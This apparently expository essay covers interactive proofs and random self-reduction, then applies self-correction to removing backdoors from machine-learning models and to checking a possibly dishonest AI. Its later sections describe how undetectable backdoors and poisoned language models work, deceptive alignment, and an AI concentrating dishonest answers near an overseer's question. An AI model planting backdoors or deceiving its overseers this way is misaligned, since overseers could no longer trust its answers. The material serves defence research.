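To apply sum-check to logical formulas, we replace "not a" with 1 − a, "a and b" with a · b, and "a or b" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The resulting polynomial is 1 at settings that satisfy the formula and 0 at those that don't, so its sum over all settings is the number that satisfy the formula. Proving that this sum is 0 proves that no setting works. For a formula with 100 variables and length 1,000, the verifier can use a prime above 2¹⁰⁰, so that reducing the count modulo the prime doesn't change it. The verifier then exchanges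 100 rounds of messages with the prover and accepts a false count with probability below 10⁻²⁵.

### Quantified formulas and their degrees

To reach PSPACE, Shamir had to handle formulas such as ∀x ∃y (x ≠ y), which says that for every bit x there is a bit y different from it. Deciding whether such a formula is true is PSPACE-complete when it can have any number of alternating quantifiers, so an interactive proof for this problem gives one for every problem in PSPACE. The quantifiers describe a game in which one player chooses the ∀ variables and the other chooses the ∃ variables. AI debate uses such a game directly, while Shamir's protocol replaces the ∀ player with random numbers.

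For a polynomial P, "for every y" becomes the product P(0) · P(1), and "there exists y" becomes 1 − (1 − P(0))(1 − P(1)). In the example, x ≠ y becomes x + y − 2xy, which is x for y = 0 and 1 − x for y = 1. So ∃y turns it into

1 − (1 − x) · x = x² − x + 1

This equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1. The product for ∀x is therefore 1, and the formula is true.

The degree in x has risen from 1 to 2, and each further quantifier could double it. Katz bounds the degree by 2ⁿ · 3m for a formula with n variables and m clauses of three literals each. For 50 variables and 200 clauses, this bound is more than 6 × 10¹⁷, and no verifier could read a polynomial with that many coefficients.

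Shamir kept the degrees low by repeatedly renaming the variables. Alexander Shen later found a simpler method, which relies on x² = x when x is 0 or 1. We can therefore replace every power of x with x itself, and x² − x + 1 becomes the constant 1. This leaves the values at 0 and 1 unchanged but alters the others. Modulo 11, the original polynomial is 10 at x = 5, while the reduced one is 1. The reduction therefore needs a round of its own, in which the prover links a claim about the reduced polynomial to a claim about the original. For the example, the proof runs as follows modulo 11:

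1. For ∀x, the prover sends the reduced polynomial, 1. The verifier checks that 1 · 1 = 1 and draws x = 5. The claim is now that the reduced polynomial is 1 at x = 5.
2. For the reduction, the prover sends q(x) = x² − x + 1. The reduced polynomial is the straight line through q(0) and q(1), so the verifier checks that (1 − 5) · q(0) + 5 · q(1) = 1. It draws a new value, x = 3, and the claim becomes q(3) = 7.
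3. For ∃y, the prover sends 3 − 5y, which is x + y − 2xy at x = 3. Its values at 0 and 1 are 3 and −2, and the verifier checks that 1 − (1 − 3)(1 + 2) = 7. It draws y = 4, where 3 − 5y is −17, or 5.
4. The verifier computes x + y − 2xy at x = 3 and y = 4, also gets 5, and accepts.

With reductions after every quantifier, a formula with n variables and m clauses takes n(n + 3)/2 rounds, and the verifier accepts a false formula with probability at most (3mn + n²)/p, where p is a prime. For 50 variables, 200 clauses and a prime above 10¹², the proof takes 1,325 rounds and the probability is less than 1 in 30 million. Together with the tree argument, this proves the title theorem of *IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992), where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs.

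Sudan, Redlich and Saraf (2007), in *Advanced Complexity Theory*, outline a route to the same theorem that shows more directly why memory is the relevant limit. Suppose a program uses s bits of memory, and let F_i(a, b) be 1 if memory state a leads to state b after 2^i steps, and 0 if not. A path of that length has a middle state c, so

F_i(a, b) = Σ F_{i−1}(a, c) · F_{i−1}(c, b), over all states c

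As polynomials, these functions keep the same degree in each variable of a and b as i grows. The sum has 2^s terms, but sum-check reduces a claim about it to two claims about F_{i−1}, both involving one random c. The verifier can merge these two claims along a line, as it did with permanents. After s stages, it only has to check one step of the program.

### When the verifier can't do the last step

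Sum-check ends with the verifier computing h at one point. For problems in NEXP, h depends on a solution that may be exponentially long, so the verifier can't compute it alone. *Non-deterministic exponential time has two-prover interactive protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, uses separated provers as a fixed table for the solution. If the provers are honest, the table holds the values of a multilinear polynomial (degree at most 1 in each variable) that extends the solution's bits. The verifier looks up the few values it needs to compute h.

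A fraudulent table might not contain a polynomial, so the verifier has to test it, much as a user tests a program for linearity. It picks random lines along which only one variable changes and checks that the entries along each line change at a constant rate. Babai and colleagues prove that if nearly all such lines pass, the table agrees with some multilinear polynomial on nearly all inputs. The few wrong entries add little to the chance of error, because sum-check looks up values only at random points. Some problems in NEXP provably have no fast algorithm, and these were the first such problems known to have proofs that a fast verifier can check.

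### Proving an answer or correcting it

Lipton's corrector and the protocol for permanents both rely on the fact that two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points. In the corrector, n + 1 right answers on a random line through A therefore determine perm(A). In the interactive proof, a false polynomial differs from the true one at nearly every point, so a random α almost certainly exposes it.

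The corrector needs a fixed solver with a low error rate, but the verifier in an interactive proof needs neither condition. It can show the prover the matrix A from the start and toss all its coins in public, as long as it tosses each coin after the prover has sent the polynomial that the coin will test. Even a prover that is wrong about every permanent, or that lies only when asked about A, can get a false value accepted only with the tiny probability n³/p.

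In return, the prover has to do more. A solver for 20 × 20 permanents need only answer 21 random queries per run for the corrector. To act as the prover, it must report permanents of every size from 19 down to 1. If the verifier interpolates each polynomial from values it requests, a run takes 2,869 answers. One wrong answer will usually make the verifier reject, even if the original claim was true. The verifier then learns only that this prover failed to prove its claim, whereas the corrector returns a value for the permanent.

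For some problems, a prover that can answer a question may be unable to prove its answer. For example, a program that decides whether formulas have satisfying settings can determine that a given formula has none. But to prove this by sum-check, it would have to count the satisfying settings of partly fixed formulas, which seems much harder than deciding whether any exist. Lund and colleagues asked whether a prover that only answers questions about satisfiability could be used to prove such answers. If so, satisfiability would have a program checker.

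### Back to checking programs

In the interactive proof for the permanent, the prover only has to answer questions about permanents, so the program being tested can serve as the prover. This gives a program checker for the permanent.

Babai describes how the checker also provides the test that Lipton's corrector needs. The user runs the checker on random matrices to gather evidence that the program is right on most matrices, then applies the corrector. For 20 × 20 matrices, the corrector tolerates an error rate of 1/63. If the program passes the check on 300 random matrices, the user can rule out a higher error rate with 99% confidence.

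This test requires much more accuracy than the corrector. A program that errs on 1 in 1,000 matrices of every size would give about three wrong answers in a typical check and would usually fail, although the corrector could easily correct its errors. The user could avoid this by passing each of the checker's questions through the corrector, but this would take many more calls.

PSPACE-complete problems have checkers too. Computing an honest prover's messages in Shamir's protocol takes only polynomial memory, so it is a problem in PSPACE, and the user can translate it into instances of whichever complete problem the program is meant to solve. Babai and colleagues also show how to test and correct such programs, even if the problem has no visible algebraic structure. They extend the table of yes/no answers for n-bit inputs to a multilinear polynomial over a finite field. The polynomial's values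 are also computable in PSPACE, so the user can get them from the program through the same translation and then correct them with Lipton's method of querying a random line.

The user needs n + 1 values of the polynomial to correct one yes/no answer this way. A program that handles everyday questions well but fails on the translated ones won't pass the test.

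## Which problems allow random self-reduction, and which probably do not?

A harder problem can have a random self-reduction even when an easier one seems to have none. Computing the permanent has one, and a program for computing permanents could also be used to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable. But nobody has found a random self-reduction for satisfiability, and there is good evidence against the simplest kind.

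### Problems from cryptography

The earlier reduction for discrete logarithms multiplies the input by the base raised to a random exponent r and subtracts r from the solver's answer. It works even if the solver is nearly always wrong, because anyone can check a proposed exponent by raising the base to it.

Modulo 11, the successive powers of 2 are 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Suppose the solver is right only on input 5, whose logarithm is 4, and the user wants the logarithm of 7. If the user draws r = 7, then 2⁷ is 7, and the query is 7 × 7 = 49, which is 5. The solver answers 4, and 4 − 7 = −3, which is equivalent to 7 because the powers repeat every 10 steps. The user then checks that 2⁷ is 7. The other nine values of r give exponents that fail this check, so the user needs ten attempts on average. If the solver is right on 1% of inputs, 459 attempts succeed with probability 99%, however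 large the prime. The method never changes the prime or the base, so right answers for other primes don't help with a prime for which the solver always fails.

Goldwasser and Micali's reduction for deciding whether a number is a square modulo N multiplies the number by a random square. RSA encrypts a message by raising it to a fixed power e modulo N. To invert RSA, the user multiplies the encrypted message by r^e for a random r, then divides the solver's answer by r.

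### Complete problems above NP

If a problem lacks such algebraic structure, a polynomial that extends its truth table can supply it. A user can correct programs for PSPACE-complete problems this way, and the construction also shows where the method fails for satisfiability.

One example is a problem with two-bit inputs whose answer is no (0) for 10 and yes (1) for the other three. The polynomial 1 − x + xy matches these answers on all four inputs. Working modulo 5, the corrector might find the answer for 10 by drawing the direction (2, 3) and querying the polynomial at (3, 3), (0, 1) and (2, 4). The values are 2, 1 and 2. With the weights 3, −3 and 1 from before, the result is 6 − 3 + 2 = 5, which is 0 modulo 5, so the answer is no.

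The value 2 at (3, 3) is a weighted sum of all four entries in the table, and for n-bit inputs the sum has 2ⁿ terms. A program with exponential time or a moderate amount of memory can add them up. The user can therefore correct programs for complete problems in EXP (the problems solvable in exponential time) as for PSPACE, by translating each query into questions for the solver. If the complete problem is evaluating the polynomial itself, the queries need no translation and are uniformly random.

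For satisfiability, adding up exponentially many answers is a counting problem, and nobody knows how to do it quickly with a program that only decides whether a satisfying setting exists. But Feigenbaum and Fortnow found random self-reductions for two problems whose answers give a little more information about the count: deciding whether the number of satisfying settings is odd, and deciding whether more than half of all settings satisfy a formula.

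### The case against satisfiability

A proof that satisfiability has no random self-reduction would also prove that P does not equal NP, because if P equaled NP, a reduction could compute the answer without the solver. Theorists instead show that a reduction would have consequences they consider very unlikely.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that if any NP-complete problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, one that fixes all its queries before receiving any answers, then the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. A problem such as satisfiability is NP-complete because it is in NP and every other problem in NP translates into it. NP is at the first level of the hierarchy, with questions that have a single "there exists" clause, and each further level adds an alternating clause. A collapse to the third level would mean that three clauses are always enough.

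Their proof turns such a reduction into a way to convince a verifier that a formula has no satisfying setting. Suppose each run of the reduction makes ten queries, which are also formulas, and almost never fails if the answers are right. The proof then goes as follows:

1. The verifier tosses the coins for 9,000 runs and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover answers all 90,000 queries and supplies a satisfying setting with every yes.
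3. The verifier rejects if any run concludes that the original formula is satisfiable.
4. It counts the yes answers to the first query of every run, then to the second, and so on. It rejects if any of the ten counts is more than 600 below its expected value.

The prover can lie only by saying no, because a false yes would require a satisfying setting that doesn't exist. If the original formula is satisfiable, right answers would show this in nearly every run, so to hide it the prover has to lie at least once in each of those runs. With 9,000 runs and ten positions, at least one position then contains 900 or more lies. Step 4 allows the number of yes answers at a position to fall at most 600 below its expected value, which an honest prover almost never exceeds. To pass with 900 lies, the prover therefore needs the true number of yes answers at that position to be at least 300 above the expected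 value. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is about 2 in a billion for each position.

The verifier needs the ten expected values, which may be hard to compute. But the distribution of each query depends only on the formula's length, so the same ten values work for every formula of that length. Complexity theorists call such extra information advice. The advice can also include suitable coin tosses, which turns the conversation into a short written proof. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that a verifier with advice can check, and by a theorem of Yap the hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

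The argument depends on short proofs for yes answers, so it doesn't apply to PSPACE-complete problems or permanents. Discrete logarithms are consistent with the theorem. The exponent is a short proof of any yes or no answer about it, so a random self-reduction has no surprising consequence.

### Queries that depend on the input

This proof fails if the distribution of the queries depends even slightly on the formula, because the expected values are then no longer the same for all formulas of one length. Bogdanov and Trevisan removed this restriction in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2006). Their result concerns distributional problems. A distributional problem is a problem in NP together with a distribution of inputs that a fast program can sample. Suppose a non-adaptive reduction solves an NP-complete problem on every input by querying any solver that is right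 on all but a fraction 1/q(n) of the inputs of some distributional problem, for some polynomial q. Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that the hierarchy then collapses to its third level, even if the two problems are completely different.

Unless the hierarchy collapses, this rules out non-adaptive self-correctors for satisfiability and also rules out using such a reduction to base cryptography on NP-complete problems. In 1980, Even and Yacobi proposed a cryptosystem that seemed to base its security on NP-hardness. Breaking it for every key is NP-hard, but Lempel showed how to break it for most keys.

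In the new proof, the verifier must estimate the share of yes answers for each formula separately. Suppose first that no query is more than ten times as likely as it would be under the uniform distribution. The verifier hides one of the reduction's queries among a million uniformly random ones. The expected number of yes answers among the random queries doesn't depend on the formula, so the verifier can be given it as advice. If the verifier lets the prover fall at most 1,500 short of that number, the prover can lie about roughly 3,000 queries. The prover can't tell which query is hidden, so it lies about that one with probability at most about 3%. By hiding many queries this way, the verifier can estimate the share of yes answers and use it in Feigenbaum and Fortnow's protocol.

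A query that is far more likely than under the uniform distribution can't be hidden this way, but such queries are few. At most a tenth of all inputs can be more than ten times as likely, and at most a thousandth more than a thousand times. The verifier treats the answer to each of these queries as no, much as Katz and Trevisan replaced favoured positions in a codeword with zeros. The reduction must still succeed, because it has to work with any solver whose error rate is low enough, including one that always answers no on those inputs. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) simplified the protocol so that, after an initial check of how likely the queries are, the verifier no longer has to keep its coin tosses secret.

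### Adaptive reductions

The survey *Average-Case Complexity* notes that these theorems do not rule out adaptive reductions, or reductions that use the solver's code and so work only when the solver is an actual program.

Feigenbaum and Fortnow's theorem covers adaptive self-reductions if the number of rounds grows no faster than log n. With more rounds, their proof fails because a false no changes the later queries. The changed queries may have more true yes answers than expected, and the prover can then answer no to some of those without making the count of yes answers suspiciously low. They estimate that the number of runs a prover can spoil doubles with each round. With one query per round, ten rounds would require about 170 million runs, and a hundred rounds more than 10⁶³.

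Adaptive reductions are more powerful than non-adaptive ones, under an assumption about triple-exponential time. Given that assumption, Feigenbaum and colleagues constructed a problem in NP that has an adaptive random self-reduction but no non-adaptive one. The problem is trivial for most input lengths. For the others, the answer is yes for every input from some hidden threshold onward. An adaptive reduction finds the threshold by binary search, whereas a non-adaptive one would have to guess in advance where the search will lead. The adaptive reduction satisfies the loose definition, in which the queries may depend on the length of the input, but it makes a poor self-corrector. The search always starts with the same query, so a wrong answer to that query can mislead it every time.

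Holenstein and Künzler call it an important open question whether adaptive reductions from NP-complete problems can be ruled out in a similar way. *On Basing One-Way Functions on NP-Hardness* (2006) included results against some of these reductions, but an erratum reports a gap in the proof.

The nearest positive examples come from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai showed that a program solving random instances of one lattice problem could find approximate solutions to every instance of a related one. Several reductions of this kind are adaptive, but the approximate problems they solve are in both NP and co-NP and so are unlikely to be NP-complete.

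### Using the solver's code

Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma showed in 2007 that if satisfiability has no fast randomised algorithm, then every fast program that tries to solve it often errs on some distribution of formulas that can be sampled quickly. Their method uses the program's code to write a formula that encodes the statement that the program fails on some input, then runs the program on that formula. The distribution depends on the program, so this doesn't produce a single distribution that is hard for all fast programs.

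In 2018, Shuichi Hirahara found another kind of reduction, for time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a given number of steps. Proofs of this kind build short programs that contain the solver as a subroutine. These programs meet the time limit only if the solver is a fast program, so the proofs don't work when the solver is an arbitrary black box.

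In 2021 Hirahara proved that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average under every distribution that a fast program can sample, then each of these problems has an algorithm that takes at most 2^(O(n/log n)) steps on every input. This bound is far above polynomial time, since for n = 1,000 the exponent is about 100 times an unspecified constant.

Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, identify what a proof for polynomial time would need. They compare two tasks in which a program must distinguish strings that have a description of length s that runs in t steps from strings that have no description of about that length, even with a longer time limit. The longer limit is a fixed power of t in the first task, but only t plus a fixed power of the string's length in the second. If the descriptions may consult an oracle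 for problems in the hierarchy, the first task is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the second is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on every input.

It is therefore necessary and sufficient to show that a fast program for the first task yields one for the second. Goldberg and colleagues also show that this step fails relative to some oracle, so no proof that holds relative to every oracle can establish it. Even a complete proof wouldn't give a user a corrector for one particular program, because it would assume fast average-case programs for the whole hierarchy.

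### Searching for reductions by machine

For most of the subject's history, experts derived random self-reductions by hand. Erata and colleagues built a system called Bitween to search for them, and tested it on 80 functions of real numbers, from squares and logarithms to functions used in neural networks. Bitween evaluates a function at random x and r and at x + r, x − r and x · r. It multiplies these values in all combinations up to degree 2 or 3, then uses linear regression to look for a short equation relating the products. It found reductions for 43 of the 80 functions, in an average of five seconds each.

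One of them is for the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), for which Erata and colleagues know of no earlier reduction:

σ(x) = σ(x + r) · (σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r) · σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r))

The formula follows from the rule for exponentials, because σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) = e^x. If e^x = 3 and e^r = 2, then σ(x + r) = 6/7 and σ(r) = 2/3, and the formula gives 3/4, which is σ(x). If the answers are approximate, the formula can greatly magnify their errors. For x = 0 and r = 10, an error of 0.00001 in σ(x + r) can change the result from 0.50 to 0.56.

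In a second version, a language model proposes other queries and uses Bitween's regression and verification tools. With Claude Opus 4.1, this version found reductions for 64 of the 80 functions, compared with about 51 for the same model without those tools.

To verify a candidate equation, the algebra program SymPy moves all the terms to one side and tries to simplify them to zero. The version with Opus 4.1 returned 1,628 equations that passed and 26 that didn't. Erata and colleagues then removed by hand the verified equations that were trivial, redundant or not reductions, which left 793.

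SymPy's check proves that an equation is true, but not that its queries are random. For f(x) = e^(x²), the system found that f(x) · f(y) = f(√(x² + y²)). The query √(x² + y²) is always at least |x|. Suppose a solver for inputs from −10 to 10 is wrong only above 9.9 and below −9.9. Its error rate is 1%, but for x = 9.95 every such query falls in the faulty region or out of range. The count of 64 therefore includes equations that can't serve as self-correctors.

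A failed search says little about the function. Linear regression found nothing for 37 functions, and the version with Opus 4.1 found equations for 23 of those, so at least 62% of the failures came from the method. One was the hyperbolic tangent, which has a textbook formula that uses only x, r and x + r:

tanh(x + r) = (tanh(x) + tanh(r)) / (1 + tanh(x) · tanh(r))

Bitween's failure on the other 14 functions doesn't show that they have no reductions, since a reduction may need terms of higher degree or queries that nobody has tried.

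## Can self-correction remove hidden faults from a machine-learning model?

A machine-learning model is usually a solver for a function that nobody can write down, such as whether a tax return is fraudulent. The developer trains it on labelled examples, and the buyer measures its error rate on further examples. This measurement misses a backdoor, which is a fault that leaves the model accurate on average but makes it misbehave on inputs that someone has chosen. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable by any feasible computation.

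In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) give the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from an outside company. The detector is right on 90% of returns, but the company has secretly made it pass every return from certain people. Or the company might sell tax evaders a small edit, such as changing "133 East 64th Street" to "133 E 64th St.", that makes the detector pass their return. Testing the detector on random returns would not reveal either scheme.

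The paper, which appeared at the theory conference STOC in 2025, shows how to use a form of self-correction to remove some backdoors without looking for them.

### What counts as a clean answer

Each permanent has one correct value, which the corrector had to recover. But real labels are noisy, and many models can have the same low error rate. Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker choose any of these models, which covers every backdoor that leaves average accuracy intact.

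A mitigator is the defender's procedure. It may query the suspect model and draw labelled examples, and it is secure if its output is essentially what a clean model would give. The formal definition uses a distribution of accurate models that depends on the data but not on the suspect model. Whichever sufficiently accurate model the attacker supplies, the mitigator's output must be almost the same as that of a model drawn from this distribution, so the attacker's choice has almost no influence on any answer.

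The clean model can still be wrong. If a tax return would mislead an honestly trained detector, it may also mislead the cleaned one.

The guarantee holds only if the suspect model has a low error rate and the data belong to a suitable family, such as data whose labels are close to a linear function. The user can check the error rate on labelled examples, but generally has to assume the condition on the data. The attacker must also have no control over the data.

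A global mitigator outputs a whole clean model, while a local mitigator outputs a label for one given input x*, as the earlier correctors do. The local approach can take much less work.

### Two random points in line with the input

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a convex region of n-dimensional space, such as a ball, and the labels are close to a linear function, which may include a constant, as in 17x + 5. The exact linear corrector doesn't work here because its queries can fall outside the region, as they did on a limited range of numbers.

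Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two points on a line through x*, each uniformly random over the region. In one dimension, for example, let the range be 0 to 100 and x* = 60. We draw x uniformly from this range, then draw x′ uniformly from whichever side of 60 contains x. Like x, x′ has a 40% chance of being above 60, and it is evenly spread within its side, so it is also uniform over the whole range.

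Suppose the model computes x/3 to two decimal places, and we draw 70 and 80. The answers are 23.33 and 26.67. Extending the straight line through them back to 60 gives 2 · 23.33 − 26.67 = 19.99, close to the correct value of 20.

In n dimensions, each trial works as follows:

1. The mitigator draws x uniformly from the region and follows the ray from x* through x to the boundary, at distance t from x*.
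2. It draws v uniformly from 0 to 1 and places x′ on the ray at distance t · v^(1/n) from x*.
3. It queries the model at x and x′ and extends the line through the two answers back to x*.

The exponent 1/n is needed because most of the volume is far from x*. In a 10-dimensional ball centred at x*, a uniform choice along the ray would put half of the points x′ within half the radius, a region that holds only 1/1,024 of the volume. An attacker could then put a backdoor in that small region and affect half of these queries.

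If x and x′ are at distances r and r′ from x*, the weights on the two answers are −r′/(r − r′) and r/(r − r′). These weights are very large when the points are close together, so the mitigator discards trials in which the second weight exceeds 4n in absolute value. It keeps at least one trial in eight and returns the median of the results from those it keeps.

Even the surviving trials magnify errors. In a 100-dimensional region, half of the points x′ are between 98.6% and 99.7% of the way to the boundary. Each trial then uses two points about 1% of t apart to determine a value at distance t, which multiplies errors by roughly 100. The theorem therefore requires very accurate answers. Suppose that, on all but 1% of inputs, the labels are within δ/(20n) of some linear function and the model is within δ/(20n) of the labels. Then for every x*, the result of 320s trials is within δ of that linear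 function, except with probability at most 4e^(−s). A failure probability of 1% requires 1,920 trials and at most 3,840 calls, however large n is. The mitigator itself uses no labelled examples.

Within the margin δ, the attacker can still decide where the answer falls. A second version of the method uses labelled examples to estimate the bias in the model's errors, then subtracts it. If the noise in the true labels is symmetric, has thin tails and doesn't depend on the input, the attacker can no longer push the expected answer up or down. For very large n, about √n · ln n examples also reduce the growth in error from a factor of order n to n^0.9. This result describes scaling and gives no guarantee at practical sample sizes, because with the constants in the proof, the bound on the failure probability drops below 1 only after more than 10¹⁷ examples.

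### Polynomials and functions of bits

For labels close to a polynomial of degree d, the mitigator draws d + 1 points on the ray instead of two and interpolates. The model may be badly wrong on a fraction 1/(20d) of inputs, but elsewhere it must be accurate to within

δ / (4 · (80nd²)^d)

to give a result within δ. For a quadratic in 10 variables, the answers have to be about 41 million times as precise as the result. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, in a closely related problem, errors must grow at least as fast as n raised to some multiple of d, so a better algorithm could not avoid a large loss.

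The paper's global mitigator handles yes/no functions of n uniformly random bits. Such a function is a sum of parity functions, each multiplied by a coordinate, as in the proof of the linearity test. The function is Fourier-heavy with threshold τ if every nonzero coordinate has absolute value at least τ. For example, the AND of two bits is Fourier-heavy with τ = ½, because all four of its coordinates have absolute value ½.

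The mitigator runs Goldreich and Levin's algorithm on the suspect model to list the parity functions with large coordinates. It then sets the model aside, estimates those coordinates from labelled examples, and adds up the corresponding parity functions to get a new model.

This works because the list is almost certain to be the same for every sufficiently accurate model. If both the model and the labels differ from a heavy function on at most a (τ/12)² fraction of inputs, the model's coordinates are within τ/3 of the heavy function's. Coordinates that should be zero are at most τ/3, and the others are at least 2τ/3, so the algorithm can separate them. A backdoor could affect the output only by changing the list, and a model this accurate can't change it. The new model's error rate can be brought close to four times the permitted rate, which is 1/576, or about 0.17%, for the AND of two bits.

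### Why averaging over nearby inputs fails

Randomized smoothing, an established defence, also queries the model several times. It makes small random changes to the input and averages the answers, or takes the most common one. Adversarial examples are small changes to an input that make an honestly trained model give a wrong answer. Smoothing helps against them because the model is usually right on most nearby inputs.

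An attacker who controls the model can make it wrong at every point near x*. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, the points within 0.1 of x* make up at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume. Making the model wrong at all of them leaves its error rate almost unchanged, but every query that smoothing makes there gets a wrong answer. The linear method spreads each query over the whole ball, so the probability that a query lands that close to x* is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

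### No shortcut for every kind of data

A user with enough labelled examples could always ignore the suspect model and train a new one. A mitigator is therefore worthwhile only if it uses fewer resources than training a new model, and no mitigator can do this for all data.

If a task has no pattern, like the table of coin tosses, queries help no more than labelled examples, up to a constant factor.

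A theorem Feldman proved in 2009 covers tasks with more structure. Suppose a mitigator worked for every distribution of inputs and was given a perfectly honest model. The user could draw a moderately large set of labelled examples, treat it as the whole population, and run the mitigator on it. The user already knows the labels and can answer the mitigator's queries without the model, so the mitigator would be a way to learn from examples alone.

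This argument doesn't apply to mitigators that require uniformly random inputs, such as those in the theorems above, because a small set of examples is far from uniform. But that requirement is severe. Tax returns, for example, aren't spread evenly over a ball, and nobody knows whether their labels are close to a linear function.

### A random input and a hostile function

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, reverse who chooses what. Their work at the Alignment Research Center defines a game for a class of yes/no functions:

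1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class, which differs from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must say which.

The defender can inspect the function's full description, whereas Goldwasser and colleagues' mitigators see only its answers. The defender must also tell whether the answer at x* has been changed, while a mitigator only has to return the answer a clean model would give. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the original and altered functions interchangeable.

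With unlimited computing time, the defender's success depends on the class's VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can almost always win if and only if ε is far below 1 divided by this dimension.

The winning strategy resembles self-correction. The defender learns a new function from the received function's answers on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and uses it to predict the answer at the given input. Such a sample has at least an 80% chance of containing no altered answers. The defender repeats this with new samples and raises the alarm if most predictions disagree with the received function's answer. With a VC dimension of 100 and ε equal to one in a million, the proof bounds the chance of a mistake at about 0.15%, if the defender repeats the process enough times.

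For parity functions, the tolerable error rate depends heavily on who chooses the distribution. Their VC dimension is n, so the limit on ε in this game is of order 1/n, whereas the parity corrector tolerates error rates up to 1/4 for any n. The attacker in this game can restrict the inputs to the n strings that contain a single 1. Parity functions can give any pattern of answers on those strings, so a change to one answer can't be detected from the others.

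If a fast algorithm can learn every function in a class from examples, under any distribution, then a fast defender exists for that class too. The converse is false. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that nobody can learn quickly but that is easy to defend, because any two of the functions differ on about half the inputs, so the attacker cannot swap in a close substitute for the original. They also show, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defence exists for the class of all small logical circuits, because an attacker can scramble a circuit to hide the change.

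For decision trees, which test one input bit at a time, defence can be faster than learning. If the inputs are uniform, the defender only needs to count the tests the tree makes on the given input. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves (end points) and ε is 2⁻⁴⁰. If f and f* give different answers at x* after a and b tests respectively, they also disagree on every input that gives the same results on those tests, which is at least a fraction 2^(−a−b) of all inputs. This fraction can be at most ε, so a + b is at least 40, and one of the two trees makes at least 20 tests. A random input needs 20 or more tests in f with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, so the long path is almost always in f*.

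Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well when it detects signs of training and badly when it doesn't. They point out that the analogy doesn't extend to the random trigger, since nothing forces a deceptive system to misbehave on a randomly chosen input. They also find defences based on learning unsatisfying, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception. They have more hope for defences that examine how a model computes its answer, as the test for decision trees does.

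### Why not learn the function again?

A user who knows that the labels are nearly linear could fit a new linear function instead of cleaning an untrusted model, but Goldwasser and colleagues argue that this takes more labelled examples. The number needed to fit a linear function grows at least in proportion to the number of variables, here 10,000. The basic mitigator makes at most 3,840 calls to the model, and the user needs only a few hundred labelled examples to check the model's accuracy.

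This reply is convincing for a user who has few labelled examples and few questions. But a fitted function answers every later question with very little computation, while the local mitigator needs thousands of calls to the model for each one. With 10,000 variables, the model's answers also have to be 200,000 times as precise as the result.

For polynomials, the mitigator saves more work but needs greater precision. A general cubic in 1,000 variables has about 168 million coefficients to learn, while the mitigator makes four calls per trial. But in this case the theorem requires answers about 10¹⁸ times as precise as the result, which is beyond ordinary double-precision arithmetic.

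The reply is stronger for functions of bits, where the saving is in computing time. Decision trees that make at most log₂ n tests are an example. The known method for learning them from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, and researchers conjecture that no method runs in polynomial time. The global mitigator runs in polynomial time, but for n = 1,000 the theorem requires a model that errs on at most one input in 36 million.

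For parity functions, the model can be much less accurate, as the mitigator's theorem allows error rates up to 1/144. Cryptographers believe that learning these functions from random examples with noisy labels is infeasible, so a user could clean a model that they couldn't have trained. The developer, however, must have trained it with something better than noisy random examples.

### Work since 2024

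Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day protect real models. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an extension of their method or a test of it on a real model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports experiments on real models with a different defence, which reconstructs the rule that decides which inputs trigger the backdoor. In the attacks Kaneko studies, the model learns this rule only from the labels of poisoned training examples, so an attacker can't plant a rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule.

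Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the attacker's secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. When the secret made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, neither did better than chance. The defender needs labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which may be hard to find if triggers are rare. The result also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the model's weights or with the randomness used in training, as in the undetectable backdoors described in 2022.

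## What would the questions put to an AI have to satisfy?

Suppose an overseer wants an AI's honest answer to one question x and knows only that the AI is honest on most questions. Let h(x) be the honest answer and P(x) the AI's answer. A self-corrector would turn x into k random queries, put them to the AI and combine the replies. Each step in the proof that this works requires the questions, the overseer or the AI to meet a condition.

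### What each step of the proof requires

If the AI is dishonest on a fraction ε of all possible queries, a query drawn uniformly at random gets a dishonest reply with probability ε. The probability may be higher if the draw favours queries related to the overseer's question x, because the AI's dishonest replies may be concentrated there. The overseer therefore needs a way to turn any question x into random queries, each with the same distribution whatever x is.

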